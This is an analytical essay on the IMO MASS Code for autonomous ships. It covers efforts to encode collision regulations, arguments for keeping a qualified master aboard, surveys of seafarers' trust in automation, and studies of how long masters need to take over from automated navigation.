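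Timing matters as much as the choice of manoeuvre. The court quoted an earlier judgment that describes the regulations as a way to keep ships out of close encounters in which officers have no time to think. A master who slows the ship ten minutes ahead, by enough for the other crews to notice, may never need the exception for immediate danger. A remote master could do the same with good radar, cameras and radio. With one minute left, however, any delay in seeing the problem or sending the order could decide the outcome.

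The MASS Code addresses the problem in this example. It says that action to avoid one collision should not create another intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the environment. It does not explain how a navigation system should determine whether an action would create such a risk.

### Attempts to turn good seamanship into code

Researchers have tried to fill this gap for years. *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* (Salter, 2018) describes how a master mariner in the British project MAXCMAS explained the regulations to the engineers who were writing the algorithms. *Autonomous Ships Can Use COLREGs Effectively*, published by The Maritime Executive, reports that the project partners concluded their system could avoid collisions even when crews on approaching ships interpreted the rules differently. The result was promising, but it came from the companies and institutions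 that had built the system.

The regulations are hard to program because they use words where software needs numbers. For example, a ship that must give way has to take "early and substantial action". *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), a study of how to train navigation software, turns this into a formula with a time limit, *t*. If an encounter persists, the ship must make its manoeuvre within *t*, and the risk of collision must be over within 2*t*. A computer can check this exactly, but whoever chooses *t* decides in advance what counts as early, perhaps for waters they have never seen. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a method that keeps some of the vagueness by combining distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into graded advice such as "strongly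 avoid" or "slightly adjust".

Encounters between several ships are harder, and much of the research leaves them out. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which develops a way to monitor compliance in real time, uses the usual rules for two ships on the open sea. Lercher and colleagues model encounters between several ships as a game in which each ship has a list of possible tracks. Avoiding collision ranks above every other duty, but giving way and holding course are not ranked against each other because the regulations don't rank them. The program looks for combinations of tracks in which no ship could do better by changing only its own.

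They tested this on seven encounters of two to four ships, and no ships collided in the chosen solutions. Some ships still broke rules, but the program could show that each breach was unavoidable, in the sense that obeying the rule would have worsened something at least as important, or something the law does not rank against it. One encounter had the same conflict as the one between the cargo ship, the ferry and the tanker, but without the shoal. Every ship with a duty to give way did so, and the only two breaches were of duties to hold course and speed, which resembles the cargo ship's solution above. The legal ranking alone did not select this solution, but the researchers' own scoring formula picked it by adding up the breaches of all the ships. Their program makes such a choice visible and lets a regulator change it, which is an advantage over a master's unexplained instinct.

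The conditions were much simpler than in a real encounter. Visibility was good, every ship chose its entire track before the encounter began, and the methods for finding a solution relied on ships exchanging proposed tracks, which officers on conventional ships do not do. The calculation also grows quickly, with 164,934 combinations of tracks in the largest encounter, which involved four ships. The researchers say work remains on repeated planning as an encounter develops and on solvers fast enough for real ships.

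*Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation* (Verma, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) starts from case law. It arranges the regulations in tiers, with immediate danger at the top, followed by ships with special status, poor visibility, narrow channels and ordinary encounters. The paper's program works down the tiers and records which rule overrode which, so that a court or an investigator can see how it reached a decision. In one of three worked examples, an autonomous ship must give way to a tanker on its starboard side, with a fishing vessel to port and shallow water close to starboard. The solution is to slow down substantially and turn slightly to starboard.

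That answer is reasonable, but the published rules produce only part of it. They rank the duties but give no way to calculate how much to slow down or how slight a turn must be to keep the ship off the shoal. The researchers appeal to good seamanship for those decisions, though good seamanship is what they set out to encode. They also assume perfect sensor data and leave poor visibility for later work.

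Encoding case law also creates problems. Verma and colleagues cite Ever Smart as authority for giving priority to a ship with a deep draught, but neither of the two questions before the Supreme Court concerned draught. A misreading built into shared software could affect a whole fleet rather than one officer's ship, though it would also be easier to correct everywhere at once. Even an accurate reading may become outdated or may not apply in every country. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Collisions* contrasts two English judgments on where the rule for ships meeting head-on ends and the crossing rule begins, and notes that foreign courts may not follow either.

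Sometimes the simplified rule also differs from the legal one. Lercher and colleagues describe the duty to hold course as keeping the original course and speed. English courts have long accepted that a ship may slow down to pick up a pilot, or follow a bend in a river, and still legally be keeping its course and speed. A program that checked only for changes from the original course and speed would count slowing for the pilot as a breach. To avoid this error, it would need to recognise what the other ship is trying to do.

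Software may still be capable of good seamanship, and a trained system may handle many encounters well without a written rule for each. So far, though, researchers have mainly encoded how to rank known duties in encounters that someone described beforehand. The master's remaining contribution is to notice when an encounter does not fit those descriptions.

### The competence a master needs

A master normally proves competence with an STCW certificate. For ships of 3,000 gross tonnage or more, a candidate must first qualify as an officer of the watch and then serve 36 months at sea as one, or 24 months if at least 12 of them are as chief mate, the master's deputy. The candidate must also meet the standards for voyage planning, ship handling, stability, emergencies and leadership. The long sea service is required partly because judgement about when to be worried is difficult to examine, unlike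 the ability to calculate stability.

In the MASS Code, IMO also wants crew on board to learn the autonomous and remote systems they will use, and to show that they can operate the ship as their duties require. If the ship works with a remote operations centre, the crew and the remote operators should train together for emergencies and system failures. This matters for a master on board, who may have to direct a fire-fighting team while someone ashore controls the engine.

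Remote operators should demonstrate that they can do the job at their level of responsibility, and have their knowledge and experience of remote operation evaluated. They also need to become familiar with each ship the company assigns them to. A master who moves from a container ship to a chemical tanker cannot rely on a general certificate for remote work. The ship's drills and the rules on a common working language should also cover the remote operations centre.

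The Code sets no training hours, syllabus or pass mark for any of this. It also does not specify how to test whether a remote master can recognise trouble without feeling the ship move or hearing the engine. Flag states will have to settle both points and consider how masters keep skills they seldom use.

Approval of the voyage plan is the most specific power that the Code reserves to the master, and it includes checking that the plan is correct. If the autonomous navigation system has drawn up the plan, the system should present it in a form the master can approve, with all the information needed to carry out and monitor the voyage. The system should also confirm to the master that it has received the plan correctly and can follow it. These provisions assume that the master can find a faulty leg in a plan that looks plausible, which takes much the same knowledge as drawing up a plan.

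Under the Code, the navigation system may choose and carry out manoeuvres to avoid collisions without the master approving each one, provided that it complies with the collision regulations, including Rule 2. The master therefore has time to think when approving the route in advance, but software may handle the three-ship encounter that leaves only minutes to act. The master can override the software, but has to recognise the need while there is still room to turn or slow down.

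## The case for keeping a qualified master aboard, and the replies

The law leaves room for a remote master, and masters could make many of their decisions from shore. The case for keeping a master aboard therefore depends on what physical presence adds.

Captain Aly Elsayed, in *MASS – Where is the Master?*, argues that keeping a qualified master aboard adds a great deal. His article appeared in Seaways, the journal of the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, while the IMO was still drafting the MASS Code. He was most worried about trials, because an experimental ship might carry technicians, scientists or software developers but no master or crew capable of operating it, and it might sail where rescue services could not reach it quickly.

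Elsayed concludes that any ship with people on board, whatever their role, must also carry a master and crew unless both the coastal state and the flag state explicitly exempt it. He says the states should consider an exemption only when they have clearly quantified the risks and emergency help is close by, as it may be near a coast or in an offshore wind farm. He accepts that in such waters a master ashore might control a ship with people on board.

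The Code that IMO later adopted is stricter than Elsayed's conclusion because it makes no exception for nearby rescue, but looser because its rule on who must be on board covers only the master, not a crew. His conclusion does not extend to ships with nobody on board, although he doubts that any ship without a master on board can yet be as safe as a conventional one.

### A master who shares the danger

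Elsayed thinks people on a ship are careful because they want to stay alive. He points to masters who refuse to leave port in bad weather, and to offshore vessels that turn back mid-job because the master fears for the ship or the people on it. He regards this alertness to danger as the most powerful factor in preventing accidents, and expects it to be weaker or absent when nobody is on board.

The idea is plausible but hard to test. Elsayed illustrates it with everyday decisions rather than accident figures, and he calls for more research. A master who stays in port may be afraid of the weather, but may also be thinking of the crew, the cargo or the inquiry that would follow an accident. A remote master has the same reasons to stay in port, except fear for their own safety.

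The master's fear also protects some people better than others. The master of a large tanker is in little danger from a collision with a small fishing boat, whose crew may drown. Sharing the ship's danger therefore gives the master a strong reason to avoid storms and rocks, but a weaker one to look out for small craft. The usual reply to Elsayed is that nobody on an empty ship needs protecting. The fishing crew still do, but a good lookout and an early change of course protect them, and the master's own exposure to danger adds little to either.

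A remote master may even judge better in an emergency than one on board, because they are not frightened or seasick and may be less tired. Hannaford and Van Hassel (2021), in *Risks and Benefits of Crew Reduction and/or Removal with Increased Automation*, describe ships on which officers keep watch for four hours in every twelve, or alternate six hours on and six off, and have other duties between watches. They concluded from a survey and interviews that smaller crews and more automation would not reduce the workload or fatigue of the remaining deck officers. A remote operations centre can bring in fresh staff for every shift, although night work is tiring ashore too.

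Distance may also make a gale seem less serious than it is. Trials could help settle which effect is larger, for instance by comparing how often masters on board and masters ashore delay departure given the same forecast.

Being on board and sharing the ship's danger does not guarantee attention. In *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, a presentation of his research at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), Asbjørn Lein Aalberg cites two groundings. American investigators blamed the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty on the watch officers' overreliance on the bridge's automated features. The container ship NCL Salten ran ashore outside Trondheim in May 2025. Police believed that nobody had activated its bridge watch alarm, which is meant to rouse an officer who has stopped responding.

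Two accidents cannot show how often presence on board fails to prevent accidents, and the Royal Majesty is an awkward example for anyone arguing for more automation. Hannaford and Van Hassel cite broader statistics. A study by the insurer Allianz attributed 75% to 96% of maritime accidents between 1912 and 2012 to human error. MUNIN, a European project that designed a concept for an unmanned bulk carrier, expected the ship to be ten times less likely than a crewed one to collide, run aground or sink. But the Allianz figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented. Hannaford and Van Hassel also point out that removing the crew may just transfer the errors to the people controlling the ship from shore.

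Elsayed's point about shared danger is strongest when a master ashore would be sending other people into bad weather. A technician who thought it too rough to sail would have to argue over a data link with a master who was in no danger and might have seen only the forecast.

### Emergencies far from help

A ship in trouble can get help quickly in port or near the coast, but far out at sea it may have to manage alone for many hours. Elsayed therefore wants a competent person on board who can take charge. He adds that no two emergencies are alike and that technology cannot offer empathy, by which he means listening to people, noticing what they are capable of and responding so that they feel understood. Empathy matters for safety because a voice from a loudspeaker may not be enough to get a frightened person on a burning ship into a lifeboat.

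The need to evacuate people is the clearest reason for having a master on board. It doesn't apply when nobody else is aboard, unless the ship picks up survivors.

The argument from firefighting is less clear because a master cannot fight a fire alone. On the typical ocean-going ship that Hannaford and Van Hassel describe, the master directs people who already know their jobs: the third mate looks after the firefighting equipment, the second mate looks after the lifeboats, and the chief mate trains the crew and watches the ship's stability. With two software engineers for a crew, the master could raise the alarm, shut doors and start a fixed extinguishing system, but could hardly send the engineers into a smoke-filled engine room. The firefighting argument therefore supports Elsayed's call for a master and a crew more than it supports the Code's rule on the master's presence.

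Some fires are easier to fight on a ship with no crew. Many engine rooms have systems that smother a fire with carbon dioxide, which also kills people, so the crew must account for everyone before releasing it. With nobody on board, the system can seal the space and release the gas at once. But if the fire starts again, or burns inside a stack of containers that the gas cannot reach, nobody is there to cool the surrounding steel with hoses. The ship and its cargo may then be lost, and the sea may be polluted.

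An empty ship also has no one aboard to make repairs. Even ships with unmanned engine rooms keep a licensed engineer on standby around the clock, according to Hannaford and Van Hassel. To do without that engineer, an owner needs duplicate machinery, more maintenance in port and a tug that can arrive in time. A master is a poor substitute for any of these, but one aboard a drifting ship might still drop the anchor by hand or secure a towline, which could prevent a grounding on a rocky coast.

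All these arguments weaken as help gets closer, so Elsayed's exception is reasonable in principle, but he does not specify how close help must be. A sensible test would compare how long help needs to arrive with how long the people on board can cope without it. Suppose a fire could force two technicians off a survey vessel within forty minutes. A rescue boat fifteen minutes away could reach them with time to spare, but a helicopter two hours away would arrive too late. The test would have to assume the worst weather in which the vessel may operate, because that weather could keep a rescue boat in harbour.

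His other condition, that the risks be clearly quantified, is much harder to meet. Suppose conventional ships on a route have one serious emergency in every 1,000 voyages. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an experimental ship would need about 3,000 voyages without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. At two voyages a week, this would take one ship almost 29 years. Authorities can pool data from similar ships, test components separately and run simulations, but each method adds assumptions. If authorities read the condition as requiring a convincing accident record, they would grant hardly any exemptions during the transition.

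### When the link fails

A remote master can command a ship only through a data link. Elsayed wrote that operators were still struggling with limited connectivity, poor reliability and high costs. These problems are his main reason for doubting that a ship without a master on board can be as safe as a conventional one.

IMO records that its safety committee heard a view in May 2026 that the Code did not sufficiently address connectivity and network governance. Its supporters wanted an analysis of network capacity, and oversight similar to that of the international system for distress communications.

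The standard reply is that the ship can enter a fallback state if it loses its link to shore. In open water with no traffic nearby, it might slow down and wait for the link to return. An autonomous navigation system might also be able to continue the voyage safely, so losing the link matters less on a ship with capable software than on one steered from shore.

Whether the fallback state is safe depends on where the ship is. A ship that stops in a narrow channel may block the path of a ferry behind it, and a ship close to shore in a gale may not have the power to hold its position. The emergency itself may also disable the link, if a fire destroys the antenna or a blackout cuts the power. Designers can install a second antenna and a battery, but they have to show that the same event would not disable both the main system and the backup.

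A fallback state also protects the ship better than it protects the people on board. If a technician breaks a leg, the ship may hold position while nobody on board has the authority or training to decide what to do next. If the ship carries no people, a lost link is mainly a navigational problem, which the owner can reduce by keeping the ship in waters where it can stop safely.

### Responsibility without the means to act

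A master on the ship is easy to identify and can usually affect what happens. Supporters of keeping the master on board can therefore argue that holding that person responsible is fair, whereas a remote master might have to answer for events that nobody ashore could influence.

The legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, uses the term "capability gap" for cases where someone carries responsibility without the information, time, authority and means to intervene needed to fulfil it. Da Luz gives the duty to help people in distress as an example. A remote master may be able to send the ship to a life raft, but cannot carry out the rescue unless its designers have provided equipment that works without a crew.

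A master on board can also fail to understand what the ship is doing. Suppose an alarm wakes the master at three in the morning while the navigation system is turning the ship, and the display does not show why. The master is present and legally responsible, but at that moment may understand less than an operator ashore who has watched the encounter develop. Under the Code, the people supervising an autonomous ship should be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions and override them, whether they are on board or ashore.

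A remote operation may also leave a better record. Da Luz notes that systems should keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. A master at sea may remember an encounter badly, or have reasons to remember it selectively. Accountability is therefore mainly a reason to give the master effective means of control. Being aboard easily provides some of these, such as a view from the window and the ability to walk to the engine room, but it does not guarantee the rest.

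### Testing an autonomous ship with a master on board

Elsayed holds that a ship can sail autonomously with a master on board, though owners might object that it can't. In normal operation the master might have very little to do, while keeping the authority and equipment to take over at any time. Carrying a master adds only a modest cost when others are sailing too, because the ship must have accommodation and lifesaving equipment for them anyway.

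Navigation software can be tested with a master aboard, because it can still plan, watch and steer for the whole voyage. But a cautious master may take over before anyone can see whether the software would have coped. The company can deal with this by recording why the master intervened and later running the same sensor data through the software in a simulator. The simulation will not be perfect, because the other ships might have reacted differently, but it puts nobody at risk.

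Having a master on board makes it harder to test whether a ship can sail with no one on it. The master may smell burning before a detector reacts, or tighten a loose fitting without reporting it, and the owner may never learn that the ship depended on such help. An owner who wants to run the ship without anyone on board must eventually test it that way. Waters with little traffic and a tug nearby would be the obvious place to begin.

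Da Luz suggests that the trials include transfers of command between remote operations centres, weak connections, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override the system under time pressure. Companies could rehearse most of these with a master on board as a safeguard. But a master who has not touched the controls for weeks may be out of practice and slow to take over.

### What each argument depends on

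The arguments for presence carry different weight on different ships.

| Argument | What it depends on most | What remains when nobody is on board |
|---|---|---|
| A master who shares the danger is more careful | People on board | Little, because the danger is to others |
| Someone must lead an evacuation | People on board and distance from help | Nothing, unless the ship rescues survivors |
| Someone must direct firefighting | A trained crew and distance from help | Risk to the ship, its cargo and the sea |
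| Someone must make repairs | Distance from help | Risk of drifting into other ships or ashore |
| The link to shore may fail | The link, and whether the ship can stop safely | Nearly all of it |
| The responsible person must be able to act | The link and the quality of the controls | Nearly all of it, for the remote master |

For a crewed ship in mid-ocean, every row of the table applies, and together they make a strong case for keeping the master on board. For an uncrewed ship on a short coastal route, the case depends mostly on the risk of losing the link to shore, and a company can improve the link or choose waters where losing it does little harm. An uncrewed ship in mid-ocean is the hardest to judge because it endangers few people but is far from help if it breaks down.

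### What ships' officers say

Captains and mates have noticed many of the same problems. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, a professor at NTNU, analysed written answers from 1,009 of them on Norwegian ships about the safety of automation and autonomy. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* describes their 2026 study as the largest of its kind in the world.

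The researchers used structural topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words which tend to occur together. They identified 12 themes:

- reliability and human control of automation in general;
- the consequences for important tasks on board;
- the reliability of the automated systems themselves;
- the ability to override them and take manual control;
- the continued presence of people;
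- the competence and awareness of seafarers;
- emergencies and crises;
- backup systems;
- enough crew on board;
- user-friendly systems and training;
- a controlled introduction of the technology;
- the ability to cope with different external conditions, such as heavy weather.

Some answers closely match the arguments above. One officer asked who would do the maintenance, and another asked, "Who will evacuate passengers?" Others asked how a ship would handle a total loss of power, or complained that crews were already too small for a crisis. Under the theme of controlled introduction, one wanted a long trial period with personnel on board, and another wanted competent outsiders to examine the companies' proposals critically.

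None of the 12 themes is specifically about the master. Officers who want people on board may be thinking of engineers, deckhands or a full crew. Their answers support Elsayed's call for a master and crew better than they support a rule that covers only the master.

The method also limits what one can conclude. A topic model can show which themes officers raise, but not whether most officers agree on them or whether they are right. According to Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), the 1,009 were among 2,016 bridge officers. About half therefore contributed no written answer to the analysis, and officers with a complaint may have been more likely to write one.

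The larger group comes from a survey that Aalberg carried out in 2023 with the Norwegian Maritime Authority and the consultancy Safetec. Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* says more than 8,000 bridge officers took part. But Aalberg himself reports 6,897 responses from seafarers of all kinds, and he analysed those of 2,016 bridge officers, 1,789 from Norway and 227 from other countries.

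The bridge officers rated their trust in existing automation at an average of 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in increased autonomy averaged only 2.19, but Aalberg gives that figure for the whole sample of nearly 7,000 seafarers, so the two averages do not cover the same people. Trust was lowest on domestic ferries, high-speed craft, small fishing vessels, and work and service vessels.

The survey measured trust in autonomy by whether people agreed that self-driving vessels would make seafaring safer and that more automation on board would improve safety. Someone who expected autonomous ships to be exactly as safe as conventional ones would have to disagree. The low score therefore shows that seafarers do not expect safety to improve, but not necessarily that they expect more accidents.

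Aalberg also examined professional commitment, which the survey measured with statements such as "I am proud to be a seafarer". The average score was 4.67 out of 5. *Pride and mistrust?*, his 2024 analysis of the 2,016 bridge officers, found that more committed officers trusted autonomy less, and that the link was strongest among younger officers. In the regression, each additional point of commitment was associated with 21% less trust. But most officers scored within a point of the maximum, and the model explained little of the variation in trust.

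The weak statistical model gives little support to the idea that the officers' doubts come from wounded pride. The survey had no question about job security, so it can't show whether they come from fear for their jobs. Aalberg suspects that officers are worried about losing their independence and the value of their seamanship. He also warns that some opinions may come from rumour, because there are still few autonomous ships to sail on.

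Aalberg and his colleagues spent nine days on three Norwegian ferry routes where an automated system could keep the ships on a set course between two docks and adjust their speed. It could not detect or avoid other vessels, so the officers still had to pay full attention. They came to trust it gradually, by watching whether it handled the ferry as they would have, and some relied on it too much.

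One of the officers' habits shows how hard it is to judge the value of people on board. As the ferry approached the dock, the system sounded an alarm for someone to take over, and if nobody did, it made an emergency stop and held the ferry in place. The company's procedures required officers to take over at any alarm, but in fog some deliberately ignored it so that the stop would give them time to look around before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether this was clever adaptation or a drift towards unsafe practice. An engineer could copy the useful part by adding a button that holds the ferry still, but people on the bridge had to discover the need for one first.

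Interviews can also reveal practices that are not in the rules. Some ferry captains told Aalberg that they gave way to large cruise ships even when the collision regulations required the cruise ship to keep clear. A ferry can turn much more easily, and the cruise ships' crews more or less expected it. Designers who relied only on the written rules would miss this. In this respect, the officers' experience is better evidence than their level of trust.

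A smaller Belgian survey had milder results. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine being a master whom the officer of the watch had called late to a close encounter. Participants first decided what they would do, then saw an AI assistant's recommendation and an indication of how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced it.

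Only 66 of the 166 people who opened the survey completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents tended to reject the idea that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing confidence in it. Most did not change their decision after seeing its advice. Their trust did not differ significantly by age or experience, or between a simple encounter and one in heavier traffic. In written comments, several worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves.

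The Belgian and Norwegian results are compatible, because an assistant advises a master who remains in charge on the bridge, while an autonomous ship may remove that master. Aalberg likewise found that officers trust autopilots partly because they can switch them off. Neither survey measured safety, though. The Belgian participants looked at still images, and the assistant's recommendations were always right, so Jirak and colleagues could not test whether participants would notice a dangerous one.

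Regulators can use opinions like these to find tasks that designers have overlooked and to predict whether crews will ignore a system or rely on it too heavily. But to determine whether ships with a master on board have fewer accidents than ships without one, regulators need records of accidents, near misses and interventions from comparable voyages.

### Masters' associations and unions

Seafarers' organisations campaigned for the Code's rule on the master's presence. David Appleton (2025), in *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee*, reports that Nautilus International, a union for maritime professionals, had "argued strongly" throughout the negotiations for the master to be on board whenever anyone else was. In June 2025, IMO's safety committee made a firm decision to require this.

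The International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA) represents about 10,000 shipmasters through 33 national associations. It worked with the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), the Nautical Institute and four flag states (Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom) on *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission for the June 2025 session. IMO found this chapter the hardest to finish.

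IFSMA has been more reserved since the Code was adopted. Its *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026) repeats IMO's announcement and adds no objection or endorsement. Autonomous shipping was on the programme of IFSMA's general assembly in August 2025, but Appleton's *Shipmasters join forces in the Faroe Islands* (2025) mentions no resolution on where the master should be.

The ITF has long expected the change to be gradual. Its representative Branko Berlan predicted "evolution, not revolution" at the hundredth session of IMO's safety committee in 2018, according to the ITF's account at the time. The federation and two Korean institutes later interviewed seafarers' organisations for *The MASS Human Element* (2023), which predicts a long transition before ships become fully autonomous. In its opening pages, David Heindel, who chaired the ITF's seafarers' section, urged regulators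 to consider seafarers' expectations and give seafarers a positive place in the industry's future.

Shipowners have emphasised other issues. In its position statement *Autonomous Ships*, BIMCO, a large shipowners' association, promises to help develop a common understanding of the risks and opportunities. It accepts that seafarers will need new skills and that smaller crews may suffer from loneliness.

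Unions' interest in preserving jobs at sea does not make their argument wrong. Nautilus's request covered only ships with people on board, where the case for a master's presence is strongest. The rule could still hurt the union's members, because it increases what an owner saves by removing the last few seafarers from a ship.

Whether one master may command several ships is still undecided. Appleton reports that IMO put off proposals to allow this until after the Code's adoption and the experience-building phase. If IMO eventually agrees, the rule on presence will still limit the practice, because a master can be on only one ship at a time and any others under the same command would have to have no people on board.

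## How long a person needs to take over from the system

A master asleep in a cabin satisfies the MASS Code's rule on presence, but to prevent a collision they must wake up, reach the controls and understand the situation while the ship can still turn away. A remote master who is looking at another ship when the alarm sounds must likewise switch their attention and understand the situation in time. Whether either can take over effectively depends on how long they need and how much time is left to act.

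### The condition for a safe handover

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, define two quantities. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. Operators may leave the controls and rely on an alarm to call them back only when

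T_DL > T_MR.

The condition compares the slowest human response with the earliest moment the automation might need help. An average takeover time therefore cannot satisfy it, because about half of all takeovers may be slower.

Each function on a ship has its own deadline for a person to take over, and the crew must meet the earliest one. If the navigation software could run unaided for another half hour but a failing pump will stop the engine in five minutes, the crew have five minutes. The automation must be able to calculate the deadline. If it cannot, Rødseth and colleagues expect the operator to stay near the controls and judge how long it is safe to be away. If nobody has taken over by the deadline, the ship should enter its fallback state.

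The MASS Code is less precise. Paragraph 8.7.4 calls for whoever takes over control to have "ample time", and paragraph 14.2.1.15, on preparing an incoming remote master to take command, gives no figure either. Unlike a planned change of command, an emergency can't wait until the incoming master is ready.

The collision regulations also require action in ample time, but mariners have never agreed on a figure. *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions*, a study of evasive manoeuvres, reports that the distance at which navigators turn is mostly subjective and reflects their experience at sea. For handovers, at least, T_MR sets a minimum, because a period shorter than the slowest expected response cannot be ample. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjortoft and Rodseth, 2020) treats this as a design requirement, under which the interface must give people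 enough time to understand what is happening and act correctly.

### From the alarm to the turn

A navigation system may not detect that it is failing, and the takeover is then delayed until someone notices the problem without an alarm. If the alarm does sound, the person on call has to hear it and get to the controls. A master in a cabin may have to wake up, dress and climb several flights of stairs. At night, the master also sees little outside until their eyes adapt to the dark.

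Next, the master has to work out where the other ships are, what the software has been doing and why it has signalled for help. The master can decide what to do and give the order only after that.

A large ship keeps moving along its old track for some time after the rudder turns, and takes much longer to slow down. Since T_MR ends when the operator is ready to act, designers have to allow for this delay when they calculate the response deadline. If a ship is ten minutes from danger and needs three minutes to turn clear, the deadline is seven minutes at most, minus any time the master spends deciding.

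Research on cars is of little help here, because the drivers studied were already sitting at the wheel and a car responds almost at once. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of driver studies, reports mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds across studies.

### What masters report about being called to the bridge

The most direct evidence on masters comes from *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a study from Gdynia Maritime University in Poland (TransNav, September 2025). Wróbel, Formela and colleagues treated a conventional ship as autonomous from the master's point of view, because it runs without the master until the officer of the watch calls. The master then has to take over with little idea of what is wrong.

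In a survey, 47 qualified masters estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, and the longest were 10 and 30 minutes. Of the 47 masters, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

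The researchers also asked masters about particular calls. Masters needed an average of 3.2 minutes in their most recent emergency and had 10.3 available, compared with 3.1 and 8.1 minutes in their most stressful one. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge whatever the reason for the call and find out how urgent it is when they arrive.

These figures are estimates from memory by a small group, and only 37 of the 47 respondents answered every question. It is also unclear whether the figures include the walk to the bridge. The researchers asked about the time needed to get there, but later write that the answers leave this out. If they do, the real times are longer.

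Three minutes is probably optimistic for an autonomous ship, because the master may arrive on an empty bridge with only the alarms and displays to rely on. On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch keeps handling the ship until the master arrives, and then explains the problem. In the most stressful calls, masters rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 cases, but the bridge alarms and messages as effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11.

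### Takeover in simulators

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 32 people in a simulated control centre ashore. Half were qualified navigators and half regularly played computer games. They supervised a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim.

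In each test, the ferry slowed down by itself to let a small boat pass, which put it on a collision course with a second boat. The ferry could not deal with both boats, so the operator had to take over within either 20 or 60 seconds. The researchers also varied whether the operator watched one ferry in light traffic or three in heavy traffic, and whether the system gave a warning.

| Time available | Task | Took over in time, with a warning | Took over in time, without a warning |
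|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | One ferry | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | Three ferries | 100% | 100% |
| 20 seconds | One ferry | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three ferries | 75% | 0% |

The percentages come from small groups, so the exact values matter less than the pattern. A minute was enough for everyone, but 20 seconds was enough only when the task was easy or a warning sounded.

Operators who took control in time did not always handle the takeover well. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was still a minimum safe distance from both boats. They estimated the probability of an adequate takeover at about 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. In three tests, the ferry collided after the operator had taken control.

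The navigators did no better than the gamers at steering a slow ferry with a joystick for a short time. This is limited evidence against the need for a qualified master, because the task did not involve a large ship's momentum, a radio conversation or a choice between colliding and running aground, where a master's training should matter more.

A Japanese experiment resembled a sudden handover on board more closely. In *Features of the time required by navigator to respond*, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) hid the simulator's displays behind a whiteboard until the scenario began, then had students, officers and captains avoid a collision. The students and officers who succeeded responded relatively quickly. They judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, so they first tried to gain time and distance. Captains took longer to respond because they first developed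 a fuller understanding of the situation.

A quick response is therefore not necessarily a sign of competence. A designer who set the response deadline from tests on students might leave an experienced captain too little time, even if the captain would have made the better decision. Captains may also need training in when to slow the ship before investigating. Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) complain in a companion paper, *Characteristics of Actions Taken by Navigators in Emergency Collision Avoidance*, that developers of autonomous ships have paid too little attention to how control can safely return to people.

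### An encounter with eight minutes to act

Suppose two ships, one of them autonomous with its master on call, are heading towards each other at 15 knots each. They are closing at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. The autonomous ship's navigation system detects the other ship 6 miles away and immediately sounds the alarm for the master. To pass safely, the autonomous ship must start to manoeuvre by the time they are 2 miles apart. The ships cover the 4 miles in between in 8 minutes, so the response deadline is 8 minutes. The last 2 miles leave another 4 minutes for the ship to turn and pass clear.

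The 2-mile limit is an assumption, and a more cautious master would want to turn earlier. But eight minutes is realistic, because it is close to the 8.1 minutes the Polish survey found for the most stressful calls.

| Person taking over | Takeover time | Distance between the ships when ready | Time left before the 2-mile limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake on board but busy elsewhere (rough value from Rødseth and colleagues) | 1 minute | 5.5 miles | 7 minutes |
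| Average master, emergency call (Wróbel and colleagues) | 2.9 minutes | About 4.5 miles | About 5 minutes |
| Nine of the 47 masters, emergency call | 5 minutes | 3.5 miles | 3 minutes |
| Average master, routine call | 6.1 minutes | About 3 miles | About 2 minutes |
| Slowest master, emergency call | 10 minutes | 1 mile | 2 minutes too late |
| Crew asleep (rough value from Rødseth and colleagues) | 20 minutes | The ships met 8 minutes earlier | 12 minutes too late |

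The average master arrives with time to spare, but the slowest arrives two minutes late. The arrangement therefore fails the test T_DL > T_MR unless the company can show that its own masters are never that slow. The survey also measured only the time until the master was ready to decide, so any hesitation after that leaves less time to act.

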